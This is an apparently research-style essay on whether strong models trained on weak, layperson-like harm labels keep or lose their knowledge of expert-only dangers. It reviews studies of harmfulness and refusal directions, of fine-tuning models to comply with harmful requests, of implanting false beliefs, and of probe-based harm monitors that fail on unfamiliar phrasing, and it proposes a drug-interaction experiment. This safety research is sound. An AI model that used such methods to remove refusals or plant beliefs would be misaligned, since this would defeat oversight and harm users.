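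A few facts about numbers prepared a model to spot malware better than thousands of realistic unlabeled examples did. This supports the optimists' view that a strong model needs only a little correct guidance. It also suggests that the guidance doesn't have to come from the dangerous subject, which would help with harms that only experts can recognize. However, a score of 0.87 means the method still ranks about one pair in eight incorrectly.

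A theoretical paper, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), also finds that the mix of examples matters. It studies labelers that rely on a misleading feature linked to certain groups of items. In its simplified model, this feature is guaranteed not to make a student do worse than its labeler if those groups are equally common in the labeler's training data and the data it labels. That condition may not hold here, because a layperson has seen very few requests with specialist names, whereas a dataset for a chemistry assistant may be full of them.

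The team also mixed math solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, and found that the methods were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the math. A student's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which requests it can judge and which even experts might dispute.

Combining the methods or averaging many probes helped in some of Canavan and colleagues' tests, but not reliably. They did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so their results don't show what a student trained on weak labels would do. Thousands of correct labels on evident harms should make "harmful" far more salient to the student than it is to an untrained model. But the labels on specialist requests could also make the labeler's blind spot more salient.

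### Letting the model write the labels

If a concept is salient enough, a developer might not need the weak labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a dataset itself and then fine-tune it on the result. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels *D* with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between them. In one of the paper's examples, the model labels the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". If it labels the first statement true, "true" becomes easier to predict for the second, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness. A set of labels scores well when a single concept familiar to the model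 explains all of them.

A Llama model picked the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers with 68.0% accuracy when trained on its own labels, and 65.5% when trained on labels from crowd workers. A version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained as an assistant without human preference labels scored higher on safety than a version trained with them, but lower on math and coding.

So harmlessness, or something close to it, seems salient in strong models. But the correct answers for the Llama test came from a majority vote of four people. If all four miss a harm, a model that recognizes it is marked wrong. The test therefore shows that models can find the ordinary concept of harmlessness without labels, but it doesn't show that they can recognize harms that ordinary people miss.

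Another task is closer to a gap in expertise, because language models are much better at it than people. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one by the man. Five annotators got only 60% right on a test sample, while a Llama model trained on its own labels got about 80%, almost the same as with correct labels. The model scored lower when its prompt included the annotators' labels as examples, so the human labels evidently limited its accuracy.

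It is less clear why the annotators' labels held the model back. The annotators labeled 48 training examples and got about 26 of them (53.8%) right. The model may have copied their stereotypes about how men and women write, or the labels may have been so close to random that the model could learn almost nothing from them. Only copying the stereotypes would be suppression, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

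Wen and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict Burns and colleagues. They added random errors to correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels, then used each set as examples in prompts. The model's own labels worked much better, although their mistakes were presumably less random. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Burns and colleagues had 13,000 labels, enough for random errors to average out, whereas a prompt holds at most a few hundred. With so few examples, a coherent set of labels identifies a concept more clearly than a noisy one, even if some of the coherent labels are wrong.

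If the labeler's mistakes consistently fit the wrong concept, the model could learn that concept instead of harm. A handful of labels that all match "sounds dangerous to a layperson" might be enough.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their method fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had to pick the better poem from each pair, with no labels and no hint about the person's taste. It did no better than chance, because the features it uses to judge poems don't include the sun.

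Yet the rule is very simple, and a few dozen correctly labeled pairs would probably be enough to teach it. A concept can thus be very easy to learn from labels even if a model would never pick it up by itself. The exception for specialist names may be such a concept. An untrained student has no reason to think that a dangerous compound becomes harmless under its trade name, so the student would look safe in a test before training. The weak labels could still teach it the exception quickly.

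## Whether knowledge of harm survives training against it

Suppose a student has learned the exception for trade names and labels a dangerous request about a restricted compound "permissible". It may still recognize the danger and have learned only to give that answer. Or training may have changed what it recognizes, so that it misses the danger as the labeler does. The student gives the same answer in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the knowledge survives, a developer might get the student to use it again with a little retraining, or read it from the student's activations and use it as an alarm. If the knowledge is gone, an expert has to supply it again.

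### Recognizing harm and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated recognizing harm from acting on it, which look like a single step when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. They did this in three small chat models: Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

These models read text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes activations for each token. The team compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting markers after the request. The model has read the entire request at both positions.

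At each position, the team averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were mostly closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the mistakes were instead closer to the average that matched the model's response. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to encode the model's judgment of harm, and those at the end of the prompt its decision about refusing.

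Subtracting one average from another gives a direction in the space of activations:

harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests, at the end of the request

refusal direction = average for refused requests − average for accepted requests, at the end of the prompt

The two directions have little in common. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

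Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations of harmless requests can make a model refuse them (up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction in Llama 3, and 100% with the refusal direction), so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The answer to a harmless request should change from "No" to "Certainly" if a direction makes the model judge the request harmful, but not if it only makes the model more likely to refuse.

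| Direction | Added to harmless requests | Subtracted from harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harmfulness | Answers shift to "Certainly" | Answers shift to "No" |
| Refusal | Mostly still "No" | Mostly still "Certainly" |

Only the harmfulness direction changed the models' judgment. The comparison isn't quite even, because the team added the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question but had to add the refusal direction to the whole prompt to get much effect. Still, *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families.

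### After training to comply

The team then trained the models to accept harmful requests, using between 50 and 400 examples, and tracked a score for how harmful a request looks to the model internally:

harm score = average over all layers of (similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average)

A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful average. After training, the models accepted harmful requests they hadn't trained on, but the harm scores of those requests were "almost unchanged", even with 400 examples. The refusal direction also mostly survived, weakening only slightly as the number of examples grew. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly changes the style of a model's responses.

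This is encouraging for recovering a student's knowledge, but Zhao's models learned only to *answer* harmful requests, not to judge whether they were harmful. A student in the weak-to-strong setup learns from permissive labels to say that harmful requests are harmless. An equivalent experiment would have trained the models to answer "No" to the question about harm, with thousands of examples instead of hundreds. The models' judgment of harm might not survive that training, even though it survived Zhao's.

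Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used a stricter test of whether knowledge of harm survives. They trained a linear probe to tell harmful from harmless prompts by a model's activations, then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples and applied the same probe unchanged. Across 72 tests on six models, the probe still usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995.

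The probe did much worse at yes-or-no classification, with an accuracy of 60% or less in 49 of the 72 tests. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores without changing their order much. Suppose harmful prompts scored around 2 and harmless ones around −2 before fine-tuning, with a cutoff at 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the two groups are as far apart as before, but the probe now classifies both as harmless. Resetting the cutoff using only harmless prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97%.

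It is also unclear how much of this ability counts as knowledge. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.83 to 0.85 on the same prompts, though the probe beat it in 67 of the 72 tests. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, did nearly as well as probes on the safety-trained versions (0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976). *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also finds that a probe can detect harm in base models, and that later training strengthens the step from detection to refusal. If the distinction comes from pretraining on an enormous amount of text, it isn't surprising that 100 examples fail to erase it. A student model's knowledge of regulated compounds also comes from pretraining.

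Other experiments found larger internal changes. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning of models that write code rotated the directions related to harmfulness by 54.4° on average. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measures the direction that separates true from false statements in a Qwen model with emergent misalignment. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.35, a rotation of about 70°.

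Training can rotate the direction that a probe reads without erasing the student's knowledge, so a new probe may still find what the old one now misses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes several such cases. To test whether a student still recognizes a harm, a researcher should therefore train a new probe after the student's training, using correct labels.

### After training on wrong labels

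Burns and colleagues did this in their weak-to-strong experiments. They fine-tuned the student on weak labels, then trained a probe on its activations with correct ones. These are average results on some of their language tasks:

| Strong model | Source of the answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not fine-tuned | Probe trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
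| Fine-tuned on correct labels | The model itself | 82% |

Training the student on weak labels, which were full of mistakes, made the right answers easier to read from its activations and closed 60% of the gap between the first row and the last. The probe also did noticeably better than the student's own answers after this training. Some of that advantage will have come from the correct labels used to train the probe, which the student never saw. But if the weak labels had badly damaged the student's knowledge of these tasks, the probe should have done worse than before.

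A loss in a small part of the data could still go unnoticed in the average. In the example with 10,000 requests, suppose that a probe on the untrained model detects 285 of the 300 expert-only harms, and that training on the weak labels reduces this to 30. That would lower the probe's overall accuracy by only 2.55 points, which a gain of 6 points elsewhere would more than offset.

Burns and colleagues compare their result with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models trained on biased labels could give very biased answers and still represent the right concept clearly. Biased labels are closer to those of a labeler with a blind spot, whose mistakes all follow a pattern. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) also reports that honest and dishonest conditions became easier to tell apart inside five models after this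 fine-tuning, but it warns that the probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning itself.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test with systematic mistakes, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, training them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high. For science questions, he accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage.

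The team trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. If it had learned to detect the model's answer, it would have repeated Bob's mistakes on his prompts.

| Probe's training | Test | Share of the gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
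| Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 89% |
| Alice's easiest questions | Bob's hardest questions | 75% |
| Bob's questions, with correct labels | Bob's questions | 98% |

The gap is the difference in AUROC between probes that track Alice's answers and probes that track Bob's. The first two rows give results for the best probing method. The second row is the closest to expert-only harms, since the probe is trained only on easy cases that the model answers correctly and tested on hard cases that the model answers wrongly.

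Results varied by subject. On the hardest science questions, the best method recovered only 40%, although the models had also learned Bob's mistakes less clearly there. Probes on middle layers usually predicted the true answer, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's answer instead. Burns and colleagues read only the final activations, so their probes may have understated how much knowledge the student retained.

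This may not carry over to permissive labels. A quirky model has to keep its knowledge because it needs the right answers when Alice's name appears. A student trained on permissive labels for restricted compounds is more like a model trained only as Bob. It still has to recognize evident harms, but nothing in its training rewards it for remembering that a compound with an obscure trade name is dangerous.

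### When training changes what a model believes

Training can also replace knowledge outright. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, written as if it were true, and trained the model on these mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

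After this training, the model generally used the falsehood in practical tasks and defended it in debates. It mostly kept the new belief even when told in a prompt that it had just been trained on something false. Internally, it represented many of the implanted claims much like true ones. By contrast, a prompt that made the most convincing case for the same falsehoods changed the model's answers, but the model still represented the claims internally like false ones.

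The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity. The implanted beliefs were fragile, and the model represented them differently from real knowledge. Knowledge of an obscure compound's regulatory status is presumably easier to overwrite than knowledge of gravity. But a permissive label is a single word, without the supporting detail that made the implanted facts convincing, and it contradicts whatever else the student's training data contained about the compound's dangers.

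The false-fact experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues show why a model's answers aren't enough to tell whether its knowledge has survived. Their fine-tuned models all asserted the falsehoods when asked new questions. The team then used a probe to score how true the true and false versions of each fact looked internally. How much higher the true version still scored varied from fact to fact, although the models had learned all the falsehoods in the same way. Permissive labels might similarly erase a student's knowledge of one compound and only suppress its knowledge of another.

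### Looking for harms that the labeler missed

If the knowledge survives, a developer could try to use it to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that flags a request when its harm score is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages, and no second model. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, on requests that the chat models had handled wrongly.

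| Chat model | Harmful requests it had accepted: Latent Guard / Llama Guard 3 | Harmless requests it had refused: Latent Guard / Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 93.9% / 45.5% | 100.0% / 84.4% |
| Llama 3 | 59.3% / 37.3% | 78.5% / 50.0% |
| Qwen2 | 54.6% / 59.4% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

The figures are the share of requests each tool classified correctly. Harmful requests that a model accepted are the closest match to suppression, and the detector missed more than 40% of them for the two newer models.

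These requests were plainly harmful, and Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar material. On harmful texts that OpenAI had collected in eight categories, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51%, depending on the category. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the same category, 50 in one case, raised this to between 83% and 95%. The figures don't measure how often the improved detector would flag harmless texts, because every text in the comparison was harmful. False alarms could be a serious problem. The Llama 2 version did well on the same texts without extra examples, but it correctly passed only 35.3% of the safe messages in another dataset.

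One reason for the poor transfer may be that these models don't represent all harm in the same way. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues also tried to make Qwen2 judge requests of this type as harmless:

| Direction subtracted | Requests that Qwen2 then judged harmless |
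| --- | --- |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The harm categories were further apart in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in the older Llama 2. If that continues, a probe trained on evident harms will become less useful for specialist ones as students get more capable. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) offers some hope. It removes the part of each category's signal that overlaps with general harm. The remainder could still strengthen the general signal in later layers, so a probe might catch a specialist harm there that it would miss in earlier ones.

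A probe may never have learned to detect harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on common sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sets, but on two new sets of harmful prompts the probes detected only 0% to 43%. The team also made harmful prompts harmless without changing the grammar, for instance by replacing a weapon with bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. They had learned to react to certain words and phrasings, and simple classifiers that counted words and phrases did almost as well on the original sets.

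A probe that detects how alarming a text sounds would miss expert-only harms, because such requests contain few alarming words. To flag a request that uses a compound's trade name, a probe trained on evident harms would have to detect what the text could lead to instead. The student would also have to connect the trade name with the danger while reading the request, and represent that danger in much the same way as an openly violent threat. None of the experiments on harmful prompts tested this. Evident harms fit both signals, so training on them doesn't determine which one the probe learns. This is the problem of the two reporters again, now in the probe instead of the student.

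Latent Guard judges the user's request, so it may miss manipulative replies. When a chatbot gently talks someone out of a friendship, the request may be innocent and the harm is in the reply. To detect that harm, a probe would have to read the activations for the reply. *HARC* computes harmfulness and refusal directions there too, though its purpose is to study requests that get past a model's refusals.

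An expert could label some restricted-compound requests for the probe, along with harmless requests that use similar names. The experiments with Latent Guard suggest that a few dozen might be enough. This is much less work than correcting a whole training set, and if the student has kept its knowledge, the probe might also flag compounds that the expert never mentioned. The labels have to come from someone who recognizes the harm, because a probe trained on the weak labeler's labels will learn the same blind spot as the student.

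### When knowledge doesn't affect the answer

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small Qwen model 1,200 logic problems and asked it whether each conclusion followed. The model answered "yes" every time, although only half of the conclusions followed. A probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument that the probe wasn't trained on.

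Most of that information had reached the model's output. The model preferred "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and this preference alone gave an AUROC of 0.89. But the preference never fell low enough for the model to say "no". Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to tell three situations apart:

| Probe | Model's own probabilities | What has gone wrong |
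| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | The cutoff is in the wrong place |
| Good | Poor | The information doesn't reach the output |
| Poor | Poor | The probe finds nothing to recover |

The last situation appeared in a task about following long paths on a grid, where the probe scored 0.58 and the model's probabilities scored 0.54.

A developer should therefore look at a student's probabilities before building a probe. In the example with 10,000 requests, the labeler flags 10% of the expert-only harms and 3% of the harmless requests. A student that learned these rates would label both "permissible", but flagging anything above a 5% probability of harm would catch every harm in the slice. This works only if the labeler flags harmless requests with specialist names less often than dangerous ones. If unfamiliar names lead the labeler to flag both equally often, training pushes the student toward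 the same probability for both, and a lower cutoff would also flag harmless requests such as chemistry homework.

The middle row of the table is the hardest to interpret. A probe trained on enough correct labels might identify harm by combining facts in the activations that the student itself never combines, much as a chemist can infer from a formula that a compound is dangerous. The tests by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence than a probe alone, because altering the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers about harm.

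Those tests also show that a judgment of harm can be only loosely connected to action. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced almost as many refusals as adding the refusal direction, but in Llama 2 and Qwen2 it produced far fewer. Even without permissive labels, then, a model may represent a request as harmful without refusing it. If a student does this with a restricted compound, the developer would have to act on the knowledge instead, for instance by sending an expert every request that the probe flags but the student lets through.

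## An experiment that would separate the views

Researchers have trained models on weak labels for harmlessness several times, but none seem to have separately scored the harms that only experts recognize. They report averages over all harmful requests, most of which take no expertise to recognize.

### What the published experiments measured

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) had GPT-2 small supervise the somewhat larger GPT-2 medium. The models had to distinguish 6,421 unsafe prompts from 5,047 safe ones. The labeler scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the strong ceiling 86.3%, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 18%. When several labelers voted on each label, the student's score rose to 75.4%, but the labelers' score rose slightly more, so PGR fell to 17%.

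The unsafe prompts came from AdvBench, which contains openly harmful requests, and S-Eval, another safety test. GPT-2 small misses many harms that any adult would notice, so we can't infer much about a layperson's mistakes from its mistakes. The ceiling also got about one prompt in seven wrong, so the student probably couldn't have recognized some of the harms even with correct labels. Ye and colleagues show one unsafe prompt that both the labeler and the student missed, but the student may have copied that mistake or made it independently.

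In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) split CAI-Harmless, the dataset behind the deception scores, into three sets of 4,000 answer pairs. They trained four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. Better labelers produced better students. With more passes through the training data, the students' accuracy fell toward their labeler's, and the largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than the smallest, which had supervised it.

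Their theory gives a reason for the decline. For some constant *C*,

|student's error − labeler's error| ≤ C · √(disagreement between student and labeler)

A student can't improve much on its labeler without disagreeing with it, yet training reduces disagreement. This limit applies to the dataset as a whole, so it doesn't determine whether the remaining disagreement falls on harms that only experts recognize or somewhere else.

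The smallest labelers in this study were right on 90.95% (GPT-2) and 92.45% (Pythia) of the pairs. If a model with 70 million parameters can do that, few of the pairs can require expertise. The GPT-2 labeler would still have made about 360 mistakes on 4,000 pairs. But Yao and colleagues report only overall accuracy and calibration, so we can't tell whether any of these mistakes concerned specialist harms.

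### A labeler outside its own subject

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem, because its labelers judged material they had never trained on. The labelers were small Qwen models trained on comparisons of how helpful two answers are. They then labeled comparisons about harmlessness, and a model 14 times as large trained on those labels. Each resulting model's win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred its answer to another answer.

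| Model | Win rate | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak labeler | 59.8% | 0% |
| Student with one labeler | 61.4% | 22% |
| Student with three labelers, weighted equally | 62.7% | 41% |
| Student with three labelers, using RAVEN | 64.0% | 59% |
| Strong ceiling | 67.0% | 100% |

RAVEN, the team's own method, first trains the student only on items where all the labelers agree, then adjusts each labeler's weight during training. In most of the team's image tests, the most accurate labeler ended up with the most weight, although training used no ground-truth labels.

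This could backfire on harms that only experts recognize. If none of the labelers recognizes a dangerous compound, they all agree that the request is permissible, and RAVEN treats it as one of the easy items to learn first. The three labelers also differed only in their random starting points, so they probably missed most of the same harms. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that such labelers may not capture the diversity of human annotators where expertise matters.

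They also ran a more specialized test, in which a labeler trained on Indian medical exam questions labeled American ones for a 70-billion-parameter medical model. The labeler got 25.7% right and the student 27.6%, compared with a ceiling of 36.4%. Neither this test nor the harmlessness test has a separate score for harms that the labeler missed but the student could recognize. The harmlessness labelers' weakness also differed from a layperson's, because they had learned what is helpful but had no training in what is harmful.

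### The nearest study from 2026

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* does have a separate score for blind spots, but it defines them differently. The study used Llama models and two collections of human judgments about chatbot answers, and it combined two ways of training the labeler with two ways of training the student. Its score is

blind-spot score = (student's confident errors where the labeler is unsure) / (all of the student's errors)

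The student makes a confident error when it gives the right answer a probability below 25%. The labeler counts as unsure if its probability for that answer is between 25% and 75%. Across the eight combinations of dataset and training, the score ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. The worst combination on one dataset used reinforcement learning for both models, while on the other dataset the labeler had ordinary fine-tuning. The labeler's training therefore seems to affect where the student fails, although eight results from one family of models can't establish much.

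A labeler that has never heard of a compound is still confident that a request about it is harmless. In the example with 10,000 requests, it might give a request with an expert-only harm a 10% chance of being harmful, which is outside the 25% to 75% range. A student could therefore copy all 270 of these mistakes and have a blind-spot score of zero.

Two other recent papers address parts of the problem. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies weak labels to biology, but to grade reasoning rather than harm. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained a larger model as a classifier on systematically weak labels from a smaller one. The larger model outperformed the smaller one at judging individual tokens but did consistently worse at judging whole documents. Safety labels usually apply to whole requests, so a strong model trained on weak safety labels may also do worse than its labeler.

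### Choosing a subject and building the slice

Dangerous drug interactions would make a good stand-in for restricted compounds. Pharmacists publish this knowledge to protect people, so researchers could release their data without helping an attacker. Suppose a user lists a parent's medicines by brand name and asks a chatbot to fit them into one daily schedule. The request would look routine to a layperson, but a pharmacist might notice two medicines that nobody should take together. A request would count as harmful if granting it as written could cause serious injury.

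The experiment could have five steps.

1. Write two sets of 10,000 requests, one for training and one for testing. Each has 1,700 evident harms, 300 candidates for the expert-only slice and 8,000 harmless requests. In an evident harm, the user might mention that a doctor warned against the combination. Each candidate needs a harmless twin with the same wording and equally unfamiliar medicines that are safe together.
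2. Get expert labels. Start with combinations to which a clinical database gives its highest warning, then have two pharmacists check them independently and drop any on which they disagree.
3. Confirm that the weak labeler misses the slice. Have it label the candidates, and keep those it passes.
4. Confirm that the student can recognize the slice. Train the same strong model on the expert labels and check that this ceiling catches nearly all of the harms.
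5. Train the student on the weak labels, then score the slice and the harmless twins separately from everything else.

Medical researchers already use similar sources for the second step. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, compared ChatGPT-5 with UpToDate's interaction checker on data from intensive care patients. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* lists drug databases and the opinions of clinicians or pharmacologists as the usual reference standards. Using both would help, because a database may flag combinations that a pharmacist would allow with monitoring.

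Checking the labels isn't enough for the third step, because a small model may label a request harmless even if it can identify the dangerous interaction between the two medicines involved. Researchers should therefore also ask it directly whether the medicines are safe together, and drop the item if it answers that they aren't. With human labelers, several people should judge each request, so that researchers don't mistake one person's slip for a lack of knowledge.

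The labeler's training data matters too. In the theory of *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, the student's advantage shrinks with the square of the difference between an unusual group's share of the labeler's training data and its share of the data the labeler labels. If the labeler was trained on almost no requests involving unfamiliar medicines, researchers should report that and keep that share the same in every condition.

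The fourth step may rule out many candidates. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that language models trained on medical text did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. The best candidates are therefore interactions that every pharmacist knows but few patients do. The ceiling should also train on medicines that are not in the test. Otherwise it could learn the interactions from the expert labels, and its score would not measure the student's prior knowledge.

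### Four control conditions

If the student misses the slice, the permissive labels are only one possible cause. Four variations in the training data or the length of training, with everything else kept the same, would help to find the cause.

#### Removing the slice

In this condition, ordinary requests replace the 300 slice items in the training data. If the student catches 20% of the harms in the main condition and 80% in this one, the wrong labels suppressed its knowledge. If it catches only 20% in both, the remaining labels may have taught it to look for requests that sound dangerous, or the fine-tuning may have damaged its knowledge in general.

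The harmless twins complicate this because, once the dangerous requests are gone, every remaining request with unfamiliar medicines is correctly labeled "permissible". The student could still conclude that requests with such names are fine. A second version of the experiment without the twins would show whether it does.

#### Placing the same errors at random

In the running example, the labeler wrongly marks 270 slice items as permissible. Researchers could correct those labels and instead mark 270 randomly chosen harmful requests as permissible. The number of errors and their direction would stay the same, but only about 42 would fall in the slice, so 86% of the slice's labels would be right.

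*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports that errors concentrated on a model's existing failures reinforce those failures. Errors in an expert-only slice differ because they fall on items that the student could get right. If the student catches the harms in that slice after training on labels with random errors, but misses them after training on labels with the labeler's real errors, the pattern of errors is responsible.

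#### Having experts correct a small share

If experts correct 30 of the 270 wrong labels, 20% of the slice will have the right label, counting the 30 harms that the labeler caught. A student that only learns how often such requests get flagged would give each one a 20% chance of being harmful and keep passing them. It would need more than 120 corrections to start flagging them, because only then would the right labels outnumber the wrong ones.

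If recall rises sharply after 30 corrections, the student must be learning more from them than a frequency. To rule out memorization, the test should use medicines that don't appear in the corrected items. The researchers could also try 60, 120 and 180 corrections to see where the change happens.

This condition needs a comparison with a student trained on the corrected labels alone. Li and Cai prove, for their simplified student, that combining weak labels with a few correct ones can beat any method that uses only the correct ones. The result requires that correct labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and that the weak labels capture most of what the student has to learn. The second requirement holds for harm in general but fails within the slice.

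#### Training for longer

The student could train on the data for eight passes instead of one, with several tests during the first pass and one after each pass. Both sides expect some decline eventually, so the timing matters more than the final score. If recall on the slice drops only after the student has learned the evident harms, a developer could stop training before the drop. If it drops earlier, no stopping point gives good results on both the slice and the evident harms.

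### What to measure

The main measure is *recall* on the slice. With 300 items and a recall of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 points in either direction. That is easily enough to distinguish a student that copies the labeler's 10% from one that matches the ceiling's 95%. Halving the margin would take about 1,200 items.

The calculation assumes 300 independent items. If the slice contains ten requests about each of 30 drug combinations, and the student treats all ten alike, the effective sample is 30 and the margin of error grows to 18 points. It is therefore more important for the slice to cover many combinations than to vary the wording of requests. Training runs also differ by chance, so each condition needs several runs.

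Researchers also need the false-alarm rate on the harmless twins, to rule out a student that simply flags unfamiliar names.

*Agreement with wrong labels* is the share of the labeler's mistakes on the test set that the student repeats. On the slice, this is close to one minus recall, so it adds information only when compared with the share for the labeler's other mistakes. A student that repeats 85% of the mistakes in the slice and 10% of those elsewhere has learned the blind spot specifically. If it repeats 60% of both, it imitates the labeler in general.

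*Probe accuracy*, measured with a new probe after the weak-label training, would show whether the student still represents the danger. The test should use medicines that weren't in the probe's training data, and a probe on the student before that weak-label training would provide the baseline.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a reproduction of the Latent Guard detector whose harmful training examples were all requests the model had refused and whose harmless ones were all requests it had answered. A detector trained on these could learn to predict refusal instead of harm, so the probe's training data in the drug experiment should include dangerous requests that the student passes and harmless ones that it flags. As that paper's title suggests, a fair test would compare the probe with the model's own behavior at the same false-alarm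 rate.

The last measure is *behavior in unrelated domains*. A model that answers only "harmful" or "permissible" has few ways to misbehave, so the simplest test is whether it also labels dangerous requests about home safety or personal finance "permissible". Researchers could then ask it open questions to look for broader misalignment. They would compare its behavior with that of a student trained on the same requests with correct labels.

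A negative result on this measure could be misleading, because only 2.7% of the training labels are permissive errors in the slice. In the experiments with bad health advice, misalignment became visible when a quarter of the data was bad. A fair test of wider damage also needs a version in which about 25% of the labels wrongly pass a harm that only an expert would catch.

### What each view predicts

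| Measure | Student's knowledge corrects the labels | Student learns the mistakes | Wrong labels cause wider misbehavior | Experts must supply the judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall on the slice | Close to the ceiling's 95% | Close to the labeler's 10% | Low | Hard to predict without expert labels, and better with them |
| Agreement with wrong labels | Low everywhere | High in the slice, lower where errors are random | High in the slice, with similar errors in other subjects | Varies between kinds of harm |
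| Probe accuracy | High | High if the knowledge survives, low if training replaces it | High, because the student still knows that the labels are wrong | High only for dangers the student already knew |
| Behavior in unrelated domains | Same as with correct labels | Same as with correct labels | Worse than with correct labels | No specific prediction |

Recall separates the first view from the other two, and behavior in unrelated domains separates the second from the third. Probe accuracy can't distinguish override from suppression, since both leave the knowledge in place, but it helps explain low recall.

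The view that experts must supply the judgments is harder to refute, because its supporters don't claim that students always copy mistakes. Their case would be weaker if, without any expert corrections, recall stayed close to the ceiling across different labelers, students and subjects. It would be stronger if recall varied widely between similar drug combinations, or if a few expert corrections made a large difference.

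Recall might also fall in the middle, at 50% for example, because a student could catch the interactions that appear often in medical text and miss the less familiar ones. Researchers should decide in advance how to divide the slice, perhaps by how confidently the untrained student recognizes each interaction. If override depends on how strong the student's knowledge is, recall should rise steadily from the least confident group to the most confident.

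The choice of labeler could also change the result. Running the experiment once with a small model as the labeler and once with laypeople would test Burns and colleagues' worry about imitation saliency. If the student overrides the small model's mistakes but copies the laypeople's, even though both miss the same interactions, then experiments with small-model labelers have made learning from human labelers look easier than it is.

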